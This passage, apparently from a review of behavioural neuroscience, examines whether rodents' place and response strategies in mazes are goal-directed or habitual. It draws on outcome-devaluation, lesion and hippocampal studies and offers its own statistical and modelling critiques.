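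Accounts of the experiment differ on several details. Khamassi and Humphries call the animals rats, but they were almost certainly mice. Kosaki and colleagues call them mice, and *Experimental Intrastriatal Applications of Botulinum Neurotoxin-A*, a review of research on the toxin that De Leonibus and colleagues used, names the strain as CD1. Kosaki and colleagues also give the period of aversion training as six days, not five, and report a result that Khamassi and Humphries leave out. When mice with the shorter training started from their usual arm, devaluing the food did not affect which arm they chose.

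That result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the turn was goal-directed. If the mice had turned left to get pellets, they should have lost their preference for the left turn from either start once they no longer wanted pellets. Kosaki and colleagues think the mice had only a weakened habit. The aversion training ran alongside the normal maze training, so the mice had many opportunities to find the spoiled pellets at the end of a run, and by the second day they had already been ill once after eating them. Kosaki and colleagues report that the 61-day group had fifteen trials a day, so four more days would allow up to sixty such encounters. These could have weakened the link between the junction and the turn without the mice expecting anything. On this account, the habit was still strong enough to produce the turn from the familiar start, but not from the opposite one, where the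 view was different.

This is a serious objection, because testing without reward is meant to exclude this kind of learning. The mice could taste the pellets every day outside the maze, so they didn't need the maze runs to discover whether they disliked them. The objection therefore remains even if an animal must taste a food again after illness to discover that it dislikes it, a possibility that Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) considered in work with levers and chains, in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*.

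However, the objection does not by itself explain the behaviour of the mice with longer training. They had the same opportunity to encounter the spoiled food, but their habit persisted. Kosaki and colleagues would also have to assume that longer training makes a habit more resistant to bad consequences, which may be true.

The experiments on the striatum weaken the objection. Before training, De Leonibus and colleagues injected one of two parts of the striatum with botulinum toxin, which stops nerve cells from releasing their chemical signals. Many researchers link the inner, or dorsomedial, part to goal-directed action and the outer, or dorsolateral, part to habit. Mice with the shorter training kept repeating the turn after the pellets lost their value if the dorsomedial part had been deactivated. Mice with the longer training repeated it less if the dorsolateral part had been deactivated.

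If the spoiled pellets had directly weakened a habit in the mice with shorter training, it is not obvious why deactivating the dorsomedial striatum should have protected that habit. One could answer that the deactivation forced these mice to rely on habit from the start, so their habit was stronger by the time they met the spoiled food. The dorsolateral result is harder to explain this way. Khamassi and Humphries note that deactivating the dorsolateral striatum did not significantly reduce how often the animals used the response strategy. The mice still made the practised turn when the region thought to support habit was deactivated, and the turn then depended on the value of the food. This seems to be the best available evidence for a goal-directed response strategy.

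The devaluation result may also hint at a place habit. The review of botulinum toxin reports that after devaluation, mice that had been repeating the turn shifted to the place strategy. A mouse that has lost its appetite for pellets has no reason to start going to the place where pellets used to be. Some of the shift could be indifference, because in a maze with only two arms to choose from, choosing one less often means choosing the other more often. But indifference would also have made the mice choose the food arm less often from the usual start, and those choices did not fall.

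Suppose instead that the mice with shorter training had learned both a goal-directed turn and a place habit. After the pellets lost their value, the turn would lose its attraction and the place habit would control their choices. From the usual start, the habit would lead them to the same arm as before. From the opposite start, it would lead them to the old food location rather than the arm reached by the practised turn. Both predictions match the reported results. This explanation is speculative, since De Leonibus and colleagues did not select or test mice for a place habit, and a habit weakened by spoiled food could give the same pattern. But their experiment does not exclude it, even though it reverses the usual pairing of place learning with goal-directed behaviour and turns with habit.

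### Place choices after a meal of the reward

Kosaki and colleagues avoided the problem of spoiled food in the maze by reducing the rats' appetite for the food instead of making them ill. In their first experiment, they opened three arms of a radial maze to form a T and trained 32 hungry rats to run from a fixed start to chocolate-flavoured sugar pellets. To pass, a rat had to make fewer than four errors over two sessions and choose correctly on the first trial of each. Seven rats failed to do this within 52 trials, and the experimenters removed an eighth because they had assigned it the wrong arm in one session. The remaining 24 needed 38 trials on average.

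Each rat then had two unrewarded probes from the opposite arm, on separate days with a session of normal training between them. Before one probe, the rat spent an hour in a feeding cage with unlimited access to the chocolate pellets. Before the other, it had an hour with its ordinary laboratory food. Half the rats had the pellets first.

The experiment includes a meal of ordinary food because a rat that has just eaten for an hour differs from a hungry one in many ways unrelated to what it expects to find in a maze. It is fuller, perhaps sleepier, and has recently been carried to another cage and back. A meal of ordinary food produces the same changes but leaves the appetite for chocolate pellets largely intact, since animals that eat their fill of one food lose interest in that food more than in others. If the rats choose differently after the two meals, a difference in general hunger should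 not be the reason.

After the ordinary food, 14 rats went to the old location and 10 repeated the old turn. After the pellets, 6 went to the old location and 18 repeated the turn. The difference between the probes was significant. The order of the probes did not seem to matter, as 9 of the 12 rats that had the pellets before their first probe repeated the turn, and so did 9 of the 12 that had them before their second.

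A rough calculation shows why these numbers support the usual pairing. If each rat followed one strategy, 14 rats had a place strategy and 10 a response strategy. If we also assume that a goal-directed rat with no appetite for the pellets would choose the two arms equally often, the four possible pairings predict different results after the meal of pellets.

| Place strategy | Response strategy | Expected place choices | Expected response choices |
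|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Habitual | 7 | 17 |
| Goal-directed | Goal-directed | 12 | 12 |
| Habitual | Habitual | 14 | 10 |
| Habitual | Goal-directed | 19 | 5 |

The observed result, 6 and 18, is very close to the first row. A general loss of motivation is also unlikely to explain it, because that should have moved the choices towards an even split, whereas the rats came to clearly prefer the turn.

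Kosaki and colleagues explain the reversal slightly differently. They think many of the rats had learned both strategies. Once the pellets lost their value, the place strategy stopped controlling the rats' choices and the response strategy took over, to the extent that each rat had learned it. They also considered whether the rats knew where the pellets had been and avoided that location because they had eaten too many. On this account, a response strategy did not affect the choices on either probe. They rejected this explanation partly because the same rats had shown no strong preference for the old location when they still wanted the pellets, which seems a good reason.

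Their other reason was that goal-directed avoidance should have made the rats slower. The rats took 9.8 seconds on average after the ordinary food and 11.7 after the pellets, a difference that was not significant. But the times varied so much that the test could easily have missed a substantial slowing. The reported statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change that runs from about 3 seconds faster to nearly 7 seconds slower.

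On either explanation, the place choices depended on the value of the pellets, so the experiment is good evidence that place choices after short training are not mostly habits. It doesn't rule out that some were. The six rats that went to the old location after eating the pellets might have been choosing at random, or some might have had a place habit. Given the totals, at most six rats could have gone there on both probes, and at least two must have done so for the difference between the probes to be significant.

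The control is also open to some doubt, because chocolate-flavoured sugar and laboratory food differ in more than whether the rat had earned them in the maze. An hour of unlimited sugar might leave a rat fuller, thirstier or more excited than an hour with its usual diet. Stress and other internal states can alter the balance between place and response, so such a change might have shifted the rat towards the turn even if it had no expectation about the pellets.

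A better control is a second food that the animal likes equally but never finds in the maze. The lever experiment in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used this method. Mice pressed for one flavour of a nutritional drink, and before the tests they drank either that flavour or one they had received only outside training. The experimenters found no difference between the conditions in how much the mice drank. With controls like these in a maze, a difference in choices would be much stronger evidence that the animals' choices depend on the food they expect.

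### Rats that slowed down but kept their course

The second experiment was meant to confirm that the response strategy is a habit. Kosaki and colleagues damaged the hippocampus in 12 rats, which makes rats rely on the response strategy, and compared them with 10 rats that had a sham operation. They did not use a task that only a fixed turn would solve because rats learn such tasks slowly, and any habit might then have come from the extra training.

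The experimenters also moved the maze towards one wall, lit it unevenly with two desk lamps, and added posters, a curtain and other objects. In a pilot study in the same room, with the maze in the centre under bright, even lighting, intact rats had not used the place strategy even after minimal training. Both groups now learned quickly, the sham rats in about 32 trials and the damaged rats in about 29. The two meals and two probes followed the same procedure as before.

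The sham rats mostly went to the old location. The meal of pellets did not significantly change this, but it made them significantly slower. The damaged rats mostly repeated the turn. The meal did not change their choices or significantly affect their speed, though if anything they ran faster after it.

Kosaki and colleagues combined the choices from both probes to assess overall preferences. Given the significance levels they report, the sham rats must have chosen the place at least 15 times out of 20, and the damaged rats must have chosen the turn at least 19 times out of 24. Combining the probes counts each rat twice, and two choices by the same rat are not independent, so the preferences are somewhat less certain than the tests suggest.

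The sham rats are a problem for the idea that a place strategy is goal-directed. They kept going to the place where they used to find food even after eating their fill of it, as a place habit predicts. Kosaki and colleagues reply that these rats had hardly learned the response strategy, because the room had such good landmarks, and so had "no other option but to rely on the place strategy". Their lower appetite for the pellets could then show only in their speed. In the first experiment, the rats could use a well-learned turn instead.

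A meal of pellets makes a rat want them less, but may not eliminate the rat's appetite for them. If the only other arm is empty, even a rat with little interest in pellets has some reason to prefer the arm where it expects them.

The choice rule from the actor-critic model can show how one loss of appetite might produce both results. Let *v* be the attraction of the expected pellets and *h* the strength of the habit of turning. The probability of choosing the place is then

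*P*(place) = exp(2*v*) / [exp(2*v*) + exp(2*h*)]

If *v* is 1 and *h* is 0.83, the rats in the first experiment should choose the place 58 per cent of the time, which matches 14 out of 24. If the meal of pellets reduces *v* to 0.28, the figure falls to 25 per cent, or 6 out of 24. If the sham rats in the second experiment had the same two values of *v* but no turning habit, they should choose the place 88 per cent of the time after ordinary food and 64 per cent after pellets. In a group of ten, this is a drop from about nine rats to six or seven, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

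These values were chosen to fit the first experiment, so the calculation shows only that the two results could have a common cause. Kosaki and colleagues could have tested this explanation better by pairing the pellets with illness in the home cage to make them disgusting. This might have pushed *v* below zero, in which case a goal-directed rat would have preferred the empty arm, whether or not it had ever learned the turn. A rat with a place habit would have kept going to the old location.

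The argument about options also counts against the other half of their conclusion. The damaged rats had no good alternative either, because the operation had removed most of their ability to use the place strategy. If unchanged choices do not show that the sham rats had a habit, they cannot show that the damaged rats had one.

So the two groups differ only in speed. The sham rats slowed down and the damaged rats did not, but the difference in slowing between the groups fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.053). With 22 rats, this result is suggestive but too weak to support the claim that the response strategy is inherently a habit.

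The lesion results also do not show that the meal reduced the damaged rats' appetite for the pellets enough to matter. Kosaki and colleagues point out that rats with hippocampal damage remain sensitive to devaluation when pressing a lever, so the damage itself probably does not prevent them from using the value of food. But their choices could still have stayed the same because the meal did not devalue the pellets enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that experimenters studying people may likewise classify goal-directed actions as habits because they have not devalued the outcome enough.

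### Choice and speed as measures

Experimenters who use levers rely on the rate of pressing, which is much like running speed. Kosaki and colleagues use this comparison to interpret the slower runs of their sham rats. If a lower rate of pressing counts as evidence of goal-directed behaviour, it may seem unfair to dismiss a slower run in the maze.

The two measures differ because a rat in a plus-maze has to set off, reach the junction and choose an arm, and the expectation of pellets might affect only how it sets off. After many rewarded trials, the maze may remind the rat of chocolate pellets and make it eager to run, while a place habit determines which arm it chooses. A meal of pellets would then make the rat set off less eagerly but would not change its choice. The rat would expect the pellets and care about them, yet its choice of the west arm would still be a habit.

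Adams and Dickinson dealt with this problem in their lever-pressing experiment by comparing earned and free pellets, because the box should have reminded the rats of both. Neither Sage and Knowlton's maze experiment nor that of Kosaki and colleagues had a comparable second food. Their latency results therefore show that the food's value affected the rats' behaviour, but not which part of the behaviour it controlled.

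Unintended factors can also easily affect speed. A rat may run slowly because the starting arm is unfamiliar, because a sugary meal has made it thirsty, or because it stops to sniff at something on the way. Comparing two probes removes influences common to both, but not those specific to the meal. A change in which arm the rat chooses is better evidence that its expectation guides its choice, provided another arm offers something it would reasonably prefer.

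Measured by choice alone, the experiments give the following results.

| Animals | Training | Choice after the food lost its value |
|---|---|---|
| Sage and Knowlton, both radial-maze tasks | Early and extended | Just as accurate |
| De Leonibus and colleagues, response strategy | 26 days | Fewer repeated the turn from the opposite start |
| De Leonibus and colleagues, response strategy | 61 days | No change |
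| Kosaki and colleagues, intact rats in the first room | About 38 trials | From 14 of 24 choosing the place to 6 |
| Kosaki and colleagues, sham rats in the second room | About 32 trials | No significant change |
| Kosaki and colleagues, rats with hippocampal damage | About 29 trials | No significant change |

The response strategy gives conflicting results. If the mice trained for 26 days ran fifteen trials a day, like those trained for 61 days, they had completed 390 trials, ten times as many as the rats in Kosaki's first experiment. Yet the mice's turn was apparently still sensitive to the value of the food, while the rats' turn was apparently already a habit. If practice alone turned actions into habits, one would expect the opposite.

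The difference might come from the species, or from the spoiled food that the mice could encounter in the maze. The rats in the first experiment may also have preferred the turn for some reason other than habit in the strict sense once the pellets had lost their appeal. Whatever the explanation, the findings do not support the rule that every response strategy is habitual.

### Place choices after longer training

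Kosaki and colleagues found that after about 38 trials, rats' place choices depended on the value of the food. Researchers commonly find that lever pressing is also goal-directed early in training, so we should expect this result if place choices and lever presses develop in the same way. The evidence on place choices is missing for a more difficult case, a rat that has gone to the same place several hundred times.

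So much practice need not produce a place habit. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, gave rats extended training on schedules in which reward depended on the number of lever presses. The rats' pressing stayed goal-directed, and their sensitivity to the value of the outcome even seemed to grow. A maze has something in common with such a schedule if the rat gets food for every correct choice and none for a wrong one.

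Kosaki and colleagues suggest that habits form more easily when an animal repeatedly experiences a single relation between one stimulus, one response and one outcome. Ordinary maze training fits this description well. They also point out that stress can promote stimulus-response strategies, and that a water maze is stressful. A finding that place choices for chocolate pellets are goal-directed may therefore not apply to rats that swim to a platform. Researchers cannot use prefeeding to test whether it does, because they cannot sate a rat on escape from cold water before a trial.

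Extending the training in Kosaki's first experiment would not be enough to test for place habits, because rats that always start from the same arm tend to switch to the response strategy with practice. The task would have to reward only the choice of place, as Tolman's did by varying the starting arm. After a few hundred trials, the experimenter would devalue the food away from the maze, then test the rats in the maze without reward. No published experiment seems to have tested an overtrained place strategy this way.

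Putting pellets in the west arm and an equally attractive sugar solution in the east arm would give rats a real alternative when the pellets lost their value, but it might also prevent them from forming the habit that the experimenter was looking for. Kosaki and colleagues cite evidence that animals keep their behaviour goal-directed, even after long training, when they continue to experience more than one relation between responses and outcomes.

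One way to avoid this problem is to train every rat with pellets only in the west arm and give it sugar solution only in its home cage. The experimenter would then pair illness with the pellets for half of the rats and with the sugar solution for the other half. All the rats would have been ill, but only the first half would have lost their appetite for the pellets. If both halves still went west equally often on their first unrewarded run, and a separate feeding test confirmed the aversion, the overtrained place choice would be a habit.

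## Place responses after brain damage and long training

Without a devaluation test on rats with a highly practised place strategy, two other kinds of experiment provide indirect evidence about whether such a strategy could be a habit. In one, researchers disabled part of an animal's brain and recorded which strategy the animal still used. In the other, they moved the goal after long training and measured how readily the animal stopped going to the old location. Researchers rarely also checked whether the animal still wanted what it had found at the goal.

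### Silencing the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus

*Place vs. Response Learning* sets out the standard view that place learning depends mainly on the hippocampus and response learning on the dorsolateral striatum. The best-known evidence comes from Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine differentially affects expression of place*. They trained rats in a plus-maze with a fixed start and a fixed food arm, four trials a day for 14 days. They ran probe trials from the opposite arm on day 8, after 28 training trials, and on day 16, after 56.

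Three minutes before each probe, some rats received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic that temporarily silences neurons. The injection went into either the dorsal hippocampus or the dorsolateral caudate nucleus (also called the dorsolateral striatum). Control rats received saline.

| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Place | Response |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Response |
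| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

The most informative result is that after two weeks, rats with a silenced caudate nucleus still went to the old location, while control rats repeated the turn. Packard and McGaugh concluded that long training leaves the hippocampal place representation intact and adds a response strategy that normally controls behaviour.

Many writers have gone further and treated the hippocampus as the source of goal-directed choices and the caudate nucleus as the source of habits. The experiment can't show this, because the food kept its value throughout. A place habit of the actor-critic kind would also fail without the hippocampus. If the place cells are silent, every *f*ᵢ(*p*) is zero, so the preferences for all directions are zero and the rat chooses at random, much as the rats with a silenced hippocampus did on day 8. A rat that planned its route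 would fail too, because it would not know where it was. On day 16, after 56 rewarded runs, a place choice could likewise come from either a plan or a place habit.

The well-known shift from place to response is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum Does Not Enduringly Disrupt*, a T-maze study with probes on the same two days, describes 12 rats that were split equally between the two strategies on both day 8 and day 16. Eight of the 12 switched strategies between the probes, so four must have moved from place to response and four from response to place. A single probe is evidently a noisy measure of what an individual rat has learned, which matters for the lesion experiments below.

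### A maze in which the order reverses

Asem and Holland, in *Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze* (2013), found the opposite order in swimming rats. They placed a plus-maze in a tank of cloudy water and hid an escape platform in the east or west arm. Each rat swam from the south arm twice a day. On probe trials, it started from the north arm and the maze had no platform.

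After two days, 8 of 10 rats in one group and 8 of 12 in another repeated the turn. Asem and Holland give the combined figure as 18 of 24, but their counts add up to 16 of 22. A result of 16 of 22 would still be unlikely by chance, with a one-tailed probability of about 0.03 instead of the 0.011 they report. By the end of training, after 20 days and 40 trials, 21 of 24 rats went to the platform's old location.

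They then drained the tank and trained 16 hungry rats in the same maze with sucrose pellets. Twelve chose the place on their first probe, after four or eight days, and 13 repeated the turn on their last. The apparatus and the landmarks had not changed, so something about escaping from water must have reversed the order in the earlier task.

Asem and Holland suspect that stress explains why rats learn a response before they learn a place. A frightened rat may quickly learn whatever movement gets it out of the water, while stress hormones interfere with its hippocampus. As it becomes used to the maze, it can begin to learn about the room. Drugs that cause anxiety push rats towards the response strategy in a submerged maze, which supports this explanation, but Asem and Holland did not measure stress in their own experiment.

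The reversal is hard to explain if place choices are goal-directed and response choices are habits. On that view, these rats began with a habit and became goal-directed through practice, the opposite of what usually happens in lever-press training. That could be right if fear promotes habits and then fades. But the rats made their late place choices after about forty escapes from the same start to the same spot, which are good conditions for forming a place habit. Without a devaluation test, we cannot tell which account is correct. The choices do show that an intact animal can develop a place strategy through long practice, so it is a mistake to treat place choices as a stage that rats pass through before habits form.

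### Going back to where the goal used to be

Place strategies can also become rigid. Khamassi and Humphries cite work by Hannesson and Skelton (1998) in which extensively trained animals kept heading for a former goal location after the goal had moved, as if they were not using a cognitive map. We would expect this behaviour from a place habit.

However, a goal-directed animal can also persist if it still believes the goal is there. Suppose a rat estimates the chance of food in the west arm as the fraction of its visits there that were rewarded. The experimenter moves the food, and the rat finds the west arm empty ten times. If it had made 40 visits before the move, all rewarded, its estimate drops to 40/50, or 0.80. If it had made 400, its estimate drops only to 400/410, or 0.98. If the rat expects no food in the east arm, then under the choice rule used earlier it goes west with a probability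 of 0.83 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

Longer training has made this rat more persistent, though it knows what it is looking for. If the food had lost its value instead of moving, the rat would have stopped favouring the west on its next run, however long its training. Testing whether a rat persists after the goal has moved therefore cannot replace testing whether it persists after devaluation.

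Rats with brain damage provide better evidence that a place response can exist without the brain structure usually thought to supply a map. Damage to the hippocampus normally impairs performance in the Morris water maze, but the rats' strong tendency to swim along the wall may be part of the reason. In *The hippocampus is not necessary for a place response*, Day and colleagues (1999) avoided this problem by starting with a platform that nearly filled the pool, so that a rat could hardly miss it and gained nothing by swimming along the wall. They then used smaller and smaller platforms. Rats with hippocampal lesions learned about as well as controls, and when the platform was absent they searched mostly in the correct quadrant.

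In a follow-up experiment, the platform appeared at random positions along the wall, so the best strategy was to follow the wall. Even brain-damaged rats that had spontaneously hugged the wall before training were slower than controls to adopt this strategy. Day and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may be necessary for "pliancy", the readiness to change one's behaviour, and not for the place response itself.

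This fits a place habit that training built gradually and new experience weakened slowly. But the abnormal slowness appeared in the rats that had originally hugged the wall, so it may reflect something about those animals as well as about place responses. The experiment also did not change how much the rats wanted to escape. A rat that badly wanted to reach the platform but remembered its last few trials poorly might also be slow to notice that the rule had changed.

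Cutting the fornix, a bundle of fibres connecting the hippocampus to deeper structures, has a related effect. Khamassi and Humphries describe work by Whishaw and colleagues in which rats with this damage could still swim to a platform location they had learned before the operation but could not learn to reach a new one.

The speed of learning may be crucial. Bast, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *From Rapid Place Learning to Behavioral Performance*, distinguish learning a new location in one trial, which needs the hippocampus, from learning a constant location over many trials, which can happen slowly without it. They suggest that the neocortex can gradually store accurate information about a place and pass it on to the systems that control movement. If so, the "place strategy" on a probe trial could come from quite different kinds of learning in different animals, and we cannot tell which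 from the label alone.

### Two controllers, each with places and cues

Khamassi and Humphries propose instead that the dorsolateral striatum carries out model-free control and the dorsomedial striatum carries out model-based control. Both regions receive information about places and individual cues, so either can produce a place strategy or a response strategy.

The proposal extends findings from lever pressing. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, or disruption of dopamine there, leaves pressing goal-directed even after training that would normally make it habitual. Damage to the posterior part of the dorsomedial striatum makes pressing insensitive to devaluation and contingency changes from the start, as does a drug that blocks the receptors thought to be needed for learning in that region. The anterior part seems to have a different function. When Ragozzino and Choi silenced it, rats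 learned a T-maze normally but had difficulty when the correct arm was switched.

The two ways of dividing the striatum make different predictions about damage.

| Damaged region | If the regions divide by strategy | If the regions divide by controller |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral striatum | Fewer response choices | Either strategy can survive, and choices depend more on the food's value |
| Dorsomedial striatum | Fewer place choices | Either strategy can survive, and choices depend less on the food's value |

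If the regions differ in which controller they support, damage need not change which arm a rat chooses on an ordinary probe, but it should change how the rat reacts when the food loses its value. Khamassi and Humphries cite only one experiment that combined damage to these regions with devaluation in a maze. That experiment, by De Leonibus and colleagues, tested animals that repeated a turn, so everything Khamassi and Humphries say about place habits in the dorsolateral striatum relies on other kinds of evidence.

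### What the striatal lesions did

In several of these experiments, damage did not have the effect that the standard view predicts. Yin and Knowlton (2004) found that dorsolateral lesions did not significantly reduce response choices in a T-maze. Botreau and Gisquet-Verrier obtained the same result, then repeated it in a second group of rats. They also gave the rats with lesions a new task in the T-maze. The rats that used a response strategy solved it by continuing to use that strategy, so they had probably learned a turn.

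Botreau and Gisquet-Verrier also trained rats to find a hidden platform in a water maze and then started them from a new position. The same proportions of rats used place and response strategies whether they had damage to the dorsolateral striatum, damage to the dorsomedial striatum or no damage. Khamassi and Humphries take this as indirect evidence against linking place strategies to the dorsomedial striatum.

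Null results like these are easy to obtain when each rat makes a single choice between two options. Suppose 80 per cent of intact rats would repeat the turn and a lesion reduces this to 50 per cent. With ten rats in each group, Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare such counts, would detect the difference only about 13 per cent of the time, and two experiments would both miss it about three times out of four. These group sizes are only illustrative, but repeated failure to find an effect is much weaker evidence of no effect than it seems.

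Incomplete damage could also produce a null result, as could a third region taking over the lost function. Even if the damage truly had no effect, this would show only that place strategies don't require the damaged region. Rats that still choose the place without a dorsomedial striatum may be using a place habit, but testing this would require devaluing the food.

Some of the positive results favour the standard view. Yin and Knowlton found that posterior dorsomedial lesions prevented rats from using a place strategy. Khamassi and Humphries could answer that these rats' place choices were model-based, so that losing the model-based controller left them with a habitual turn. On that reading, the result fits their theory but doesn't support place habits. Khamassi and Humphries also cite Chang and Gold (2004), who found that disabling the dorsolateral striatum impaired the response strategy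 only in a maze without landmarks. When the room contained plenty of cues, the rats used the two strategies as often as controls did. This is more useful than a plain null result, because the same treatment had an effect in one setting and none in the other.

Jacobson and colleagues provide the most direct positive evidence that the dorsolateral striatum contributes to place strategies. They trained rats in a plus-maze where a cue outside the maze signalled on each trial whether to go to a place or make a turn. Dorsolateral lesions after training impaired performance on both kinds of trial. If the region served only the response strategy, the lesions should not have affected place trials.

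However, a rat that could no longer use the signal to tell which rule applied would make mistakes on both kinds of trial, even if it still knew the place and the turn. The dorsolateral striatum might have been needed to link the signal to the rule, which is itself a kind of stimulus-response learning. A task that rewarded only place choices and had no signal would be a cleaner test.

A study by Moussa and colleagues bears on the theory's other claim, that response strategies can be model-based. Their rats ran laps of a T-maze at their own pace and had to alternate between the left and right arms. Dorsomedial lesions impaired learning, while dorsolateral lesions did not. Khamassi and Humphries argue that a model-free learner could not solve this task, because each turn at the junction is rewarded on about half of all visits, so the learner would give both turns a value of about 0.5.

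This assumes that the learner's state is only "at the junction". If its state also includes the last arm it visited, stored values are enough to choose the correct turn. After a visit to the left arm, turning right is worth 1 and turning left is worth 0, and after a visit to the right arm the values are reversed. Such a learner remembers its last visit but never predicts where a turn will lead. The dorsomedial lesions may have damaged that memory, so the result doesn't show that the intact rats were planning.

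Moussa and colleagues also left both arms empty for a final ten-minute session. Control rats gradually ran fewer laps, and this decline came sooner in rats with dorsolateral damage, as one might expect if the damage had weakened a habit. However, the rats could see that the food was gone, and its value had not changed. The number of laps, like running speed, also may not have the same cause as the choice of arm.

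The lesion studies are good evidence against assigning each strategy to its own part of the striatum. They are weaker evidence for assigning each controller to its own part when an animal is using places, because few of the experimenters tested how the animals responded to a change in value.

### Recognising a place without representing what is there

If the dorsolateral striatum can hold a place habit, it must receive information about the animal's location. Khamassi and Humphries propose that the hippocampus supplies this information to both the model-based and model-free controllers, and also helps the model-based controller store and search a record of which places lead to which. Removing the hippocampus should therefore impair place habits as well as planning, while a more selective disturbance might spare the habits.

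On a W-shaped track, rats earned food by alternating between the outer arms, returning to the centre in between. On the inward journey, the correct choice depended only on where the rat was. On the outward journey, it also depended on which outer arm the rat had visited last. Kim and Frank found that hippocampal lesions impaired learning of both journeys. Jadhav and colleagues impaired only the outward journey when they instead disrupted awake replay, brief episodes in which a resting animal's place cells fire again in the order of an earlier route.

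The rats with disrupted replay could apparently still use their location to choose a movement. It is less certain that they had lost the ability to plan, since the outward journey again requires memory for the last arm, and a model-free learner with that memory could manage it. Even so, the comparison shows that disrupting part of what the hippocampus does can leave a simpler use of place intact.

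Bast and colleagues separated the location signal from behaviour in the opposite way. They removed about 60 per cent of the hippocampus in rats, sparing either the septal end (nearest the septum, towards the top of the brain), the middle or the far end. All the rats had already practised finding a platform that moved every day. Rats that kept the middle section could still learn a new position in one trial, but those that kept only the septal end performed poorly, though somewhat better than chance. Their place cells still fired precisely and adjusted quickly to new surroundings. An accurate signal of position was not enough for good navigation, because it also had to reach the regions that control behaviour.

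A signal of position need not indicate what the animal will find there or how much it wants it. *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* (2019) found that place cells in rats choosing between two goals did not reflect the goals' value. In earlier studies of whether place cells mark goals at all, some experimenters saw no response to goals, while others saw extra firing near them or found that more cells had their preferred locations there. Even extra firing at a goal would not show that the cells represent the food, since it might only mark a location that the animal visits often or needs to recognise accurately.

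There is some evidence that the hippocampus does more than represent position. In *Differential functions of the dorsal and intermediate regions of the hippocampus* (2024), rats moved through a virtual arena towards the zone with the higher value. Silencing the dorsal hippocampus made their routes less direct, but they still headed for the better zone. Silencing the intermediate region severely impaired their initial aim. *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior* links reward-seeking by mice at a learned location to activity in a pathway from the dorsal hippocampus to the nucleus accumbens. The nucleus accumbens is a part of the ventral striatum that helps to select actions according to their value.

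These findings link the hippocampus to reward, but a place habit could also produce them. A model-free learner would also come to prefer whichever of two zones gave more reward, because movements towards that zone would gain higher stored values. Activity that makes a mouse seek reward at a familiar place might do so by triggering a learned response to that place. To show that the pathway carries information about the outcome, researchers would have to change the outcome's value away from the maze and test whether the pathway's effect changed with it.

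### The hippocampus at the lever

Lever experiments have tested more directly whether the hippocampus helps animals use what they know about outcomes. Rats with hippocampal damage can still adjust their lever pressing after devaluation, and Kosaki and colleagues relied on this finding to interpret their own lesion experiment. Later work suggests that this ability depends on how much training the animals have had.

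*Goal-directed actions transiently depend on dorsal hippocampus* (Bradfield, Leung and colleagues, 2020) found that silencing the dorsal hippocampus initially made rats insensitive to devaluation, but that further training overcame the deficit. The dorsal hippocampus was necessary for goal-directed pressing only soon after the rats had learned the task. Goal-directed pressing also depended for a time on the physical setting where they had learned it.

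Dhungana, Becchi and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-Directed Action Is Initially Impaired in a hAPP-J20 Mouse Model of Alzheimer's*, found a similar pattern in mice. Some carried human mutations that cause inflammation and loss of neurons in the dorsal hippocampus. The mice learned to press one lever for pellets and another for sucrose. Before each test, they ate as much as they liked of one food, then chose between the levers without reward.

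After four days of training, normal 36-week-old mice pressed more for the food they had not just eaten. Mice with the mutations pressed both levers equally, as did 52-week-old males with or without the mutations. After four more days of training, all groups favoured the food that had kept its value. Mice with more signs of inflammation in the dorsal hippocampus did worse on the first test but not on the second.

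The link with inflammation is only a correlation, and the mice had been through the whole procedure once before the second test. But the choice between two foods rules out a general loss of appetite, and the impaired mice later succeeded, which shows that they could tell the foods apart.

Contingency tests point to a different part of the hippocampus. Piquet, Faugère and Parkes (2024) found that disrupting the ventral hippocampus, but not the dorsal, made rats less sensitive to changes in whether their actions produced the outcome. They were interested in how an animal's surroundings compete with its actions as predictors of reward, which the Rescorla-Wagner equation can illustrate.

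Suppose the chamber and the lever press each have a strength of 0.5, so that together they fully predict a pellet worth 1. The experimenter then adds free pellets, which raise the chamber's strength to 1. When a press next produces a pellet, the combined prediction of 1.5 exceeds the pellet's value, so the press loses strength. If the rat could not learn that the chamber predicts pellets, the press would keep its strength and the rat would go on pressing. On this account, the ventral hippocampus identifies the surroundings, much as the hippocampus in the actor-critic identifies a place, and it need not store what the press produces.

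Kosaki's rats with hippocampal damage learned the plus-maze in only about 29 trials. Their turn had seemed habitual because a meal of the pellets did not change it. But if rats need the dorsal hippocampus to use the value of an outcome soon after learning, the damage could have made their turn insensitive to the meal, and a response strategy in an intact rat might still have been goal-directed at that stage.

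## Inferring a goal from arrival at the same place

Anyone who watches a rat swim to the same hidden platform from every side of a pool is likely to say that the rat is trying to get there. Few would first check whether it still wants what it finds there. The reasoning has three steps.

1. The animal reaches one location from several starting points.
2. Therefore no fixed sequence of turns explains its behaviour.
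3. Therefore the animal represents that location as a goal.

The second step follows as long as the starting points require different turns. A rat that turns left when it comes from the south and right when it comes from the north is not repeating a turn. The third step does not follow, because the rat may have place habits instead of a goal. Place habits can also bring it to the platform from every side, without the rat representing the platform.

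*A taxonomy of spatial navigation in mammals* (Vijayabaskaran, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reviews several simulated rats that find the platform by place habits alone and must relearn to reach a new one. It also describes an artificial agent that learned a similar solution from camera images alone and could navigate from new starting points.

Conversely, failing to reach a place from a new starting point does not prove that an animal lacks a goal. In a model inspired by insects, the agent stores a panoramic snapshot of the view from the goal and moves to make its current view more like the snapshot. This agent represents its destination, but can reach it only from nearby or along a stored chain of snapshots.

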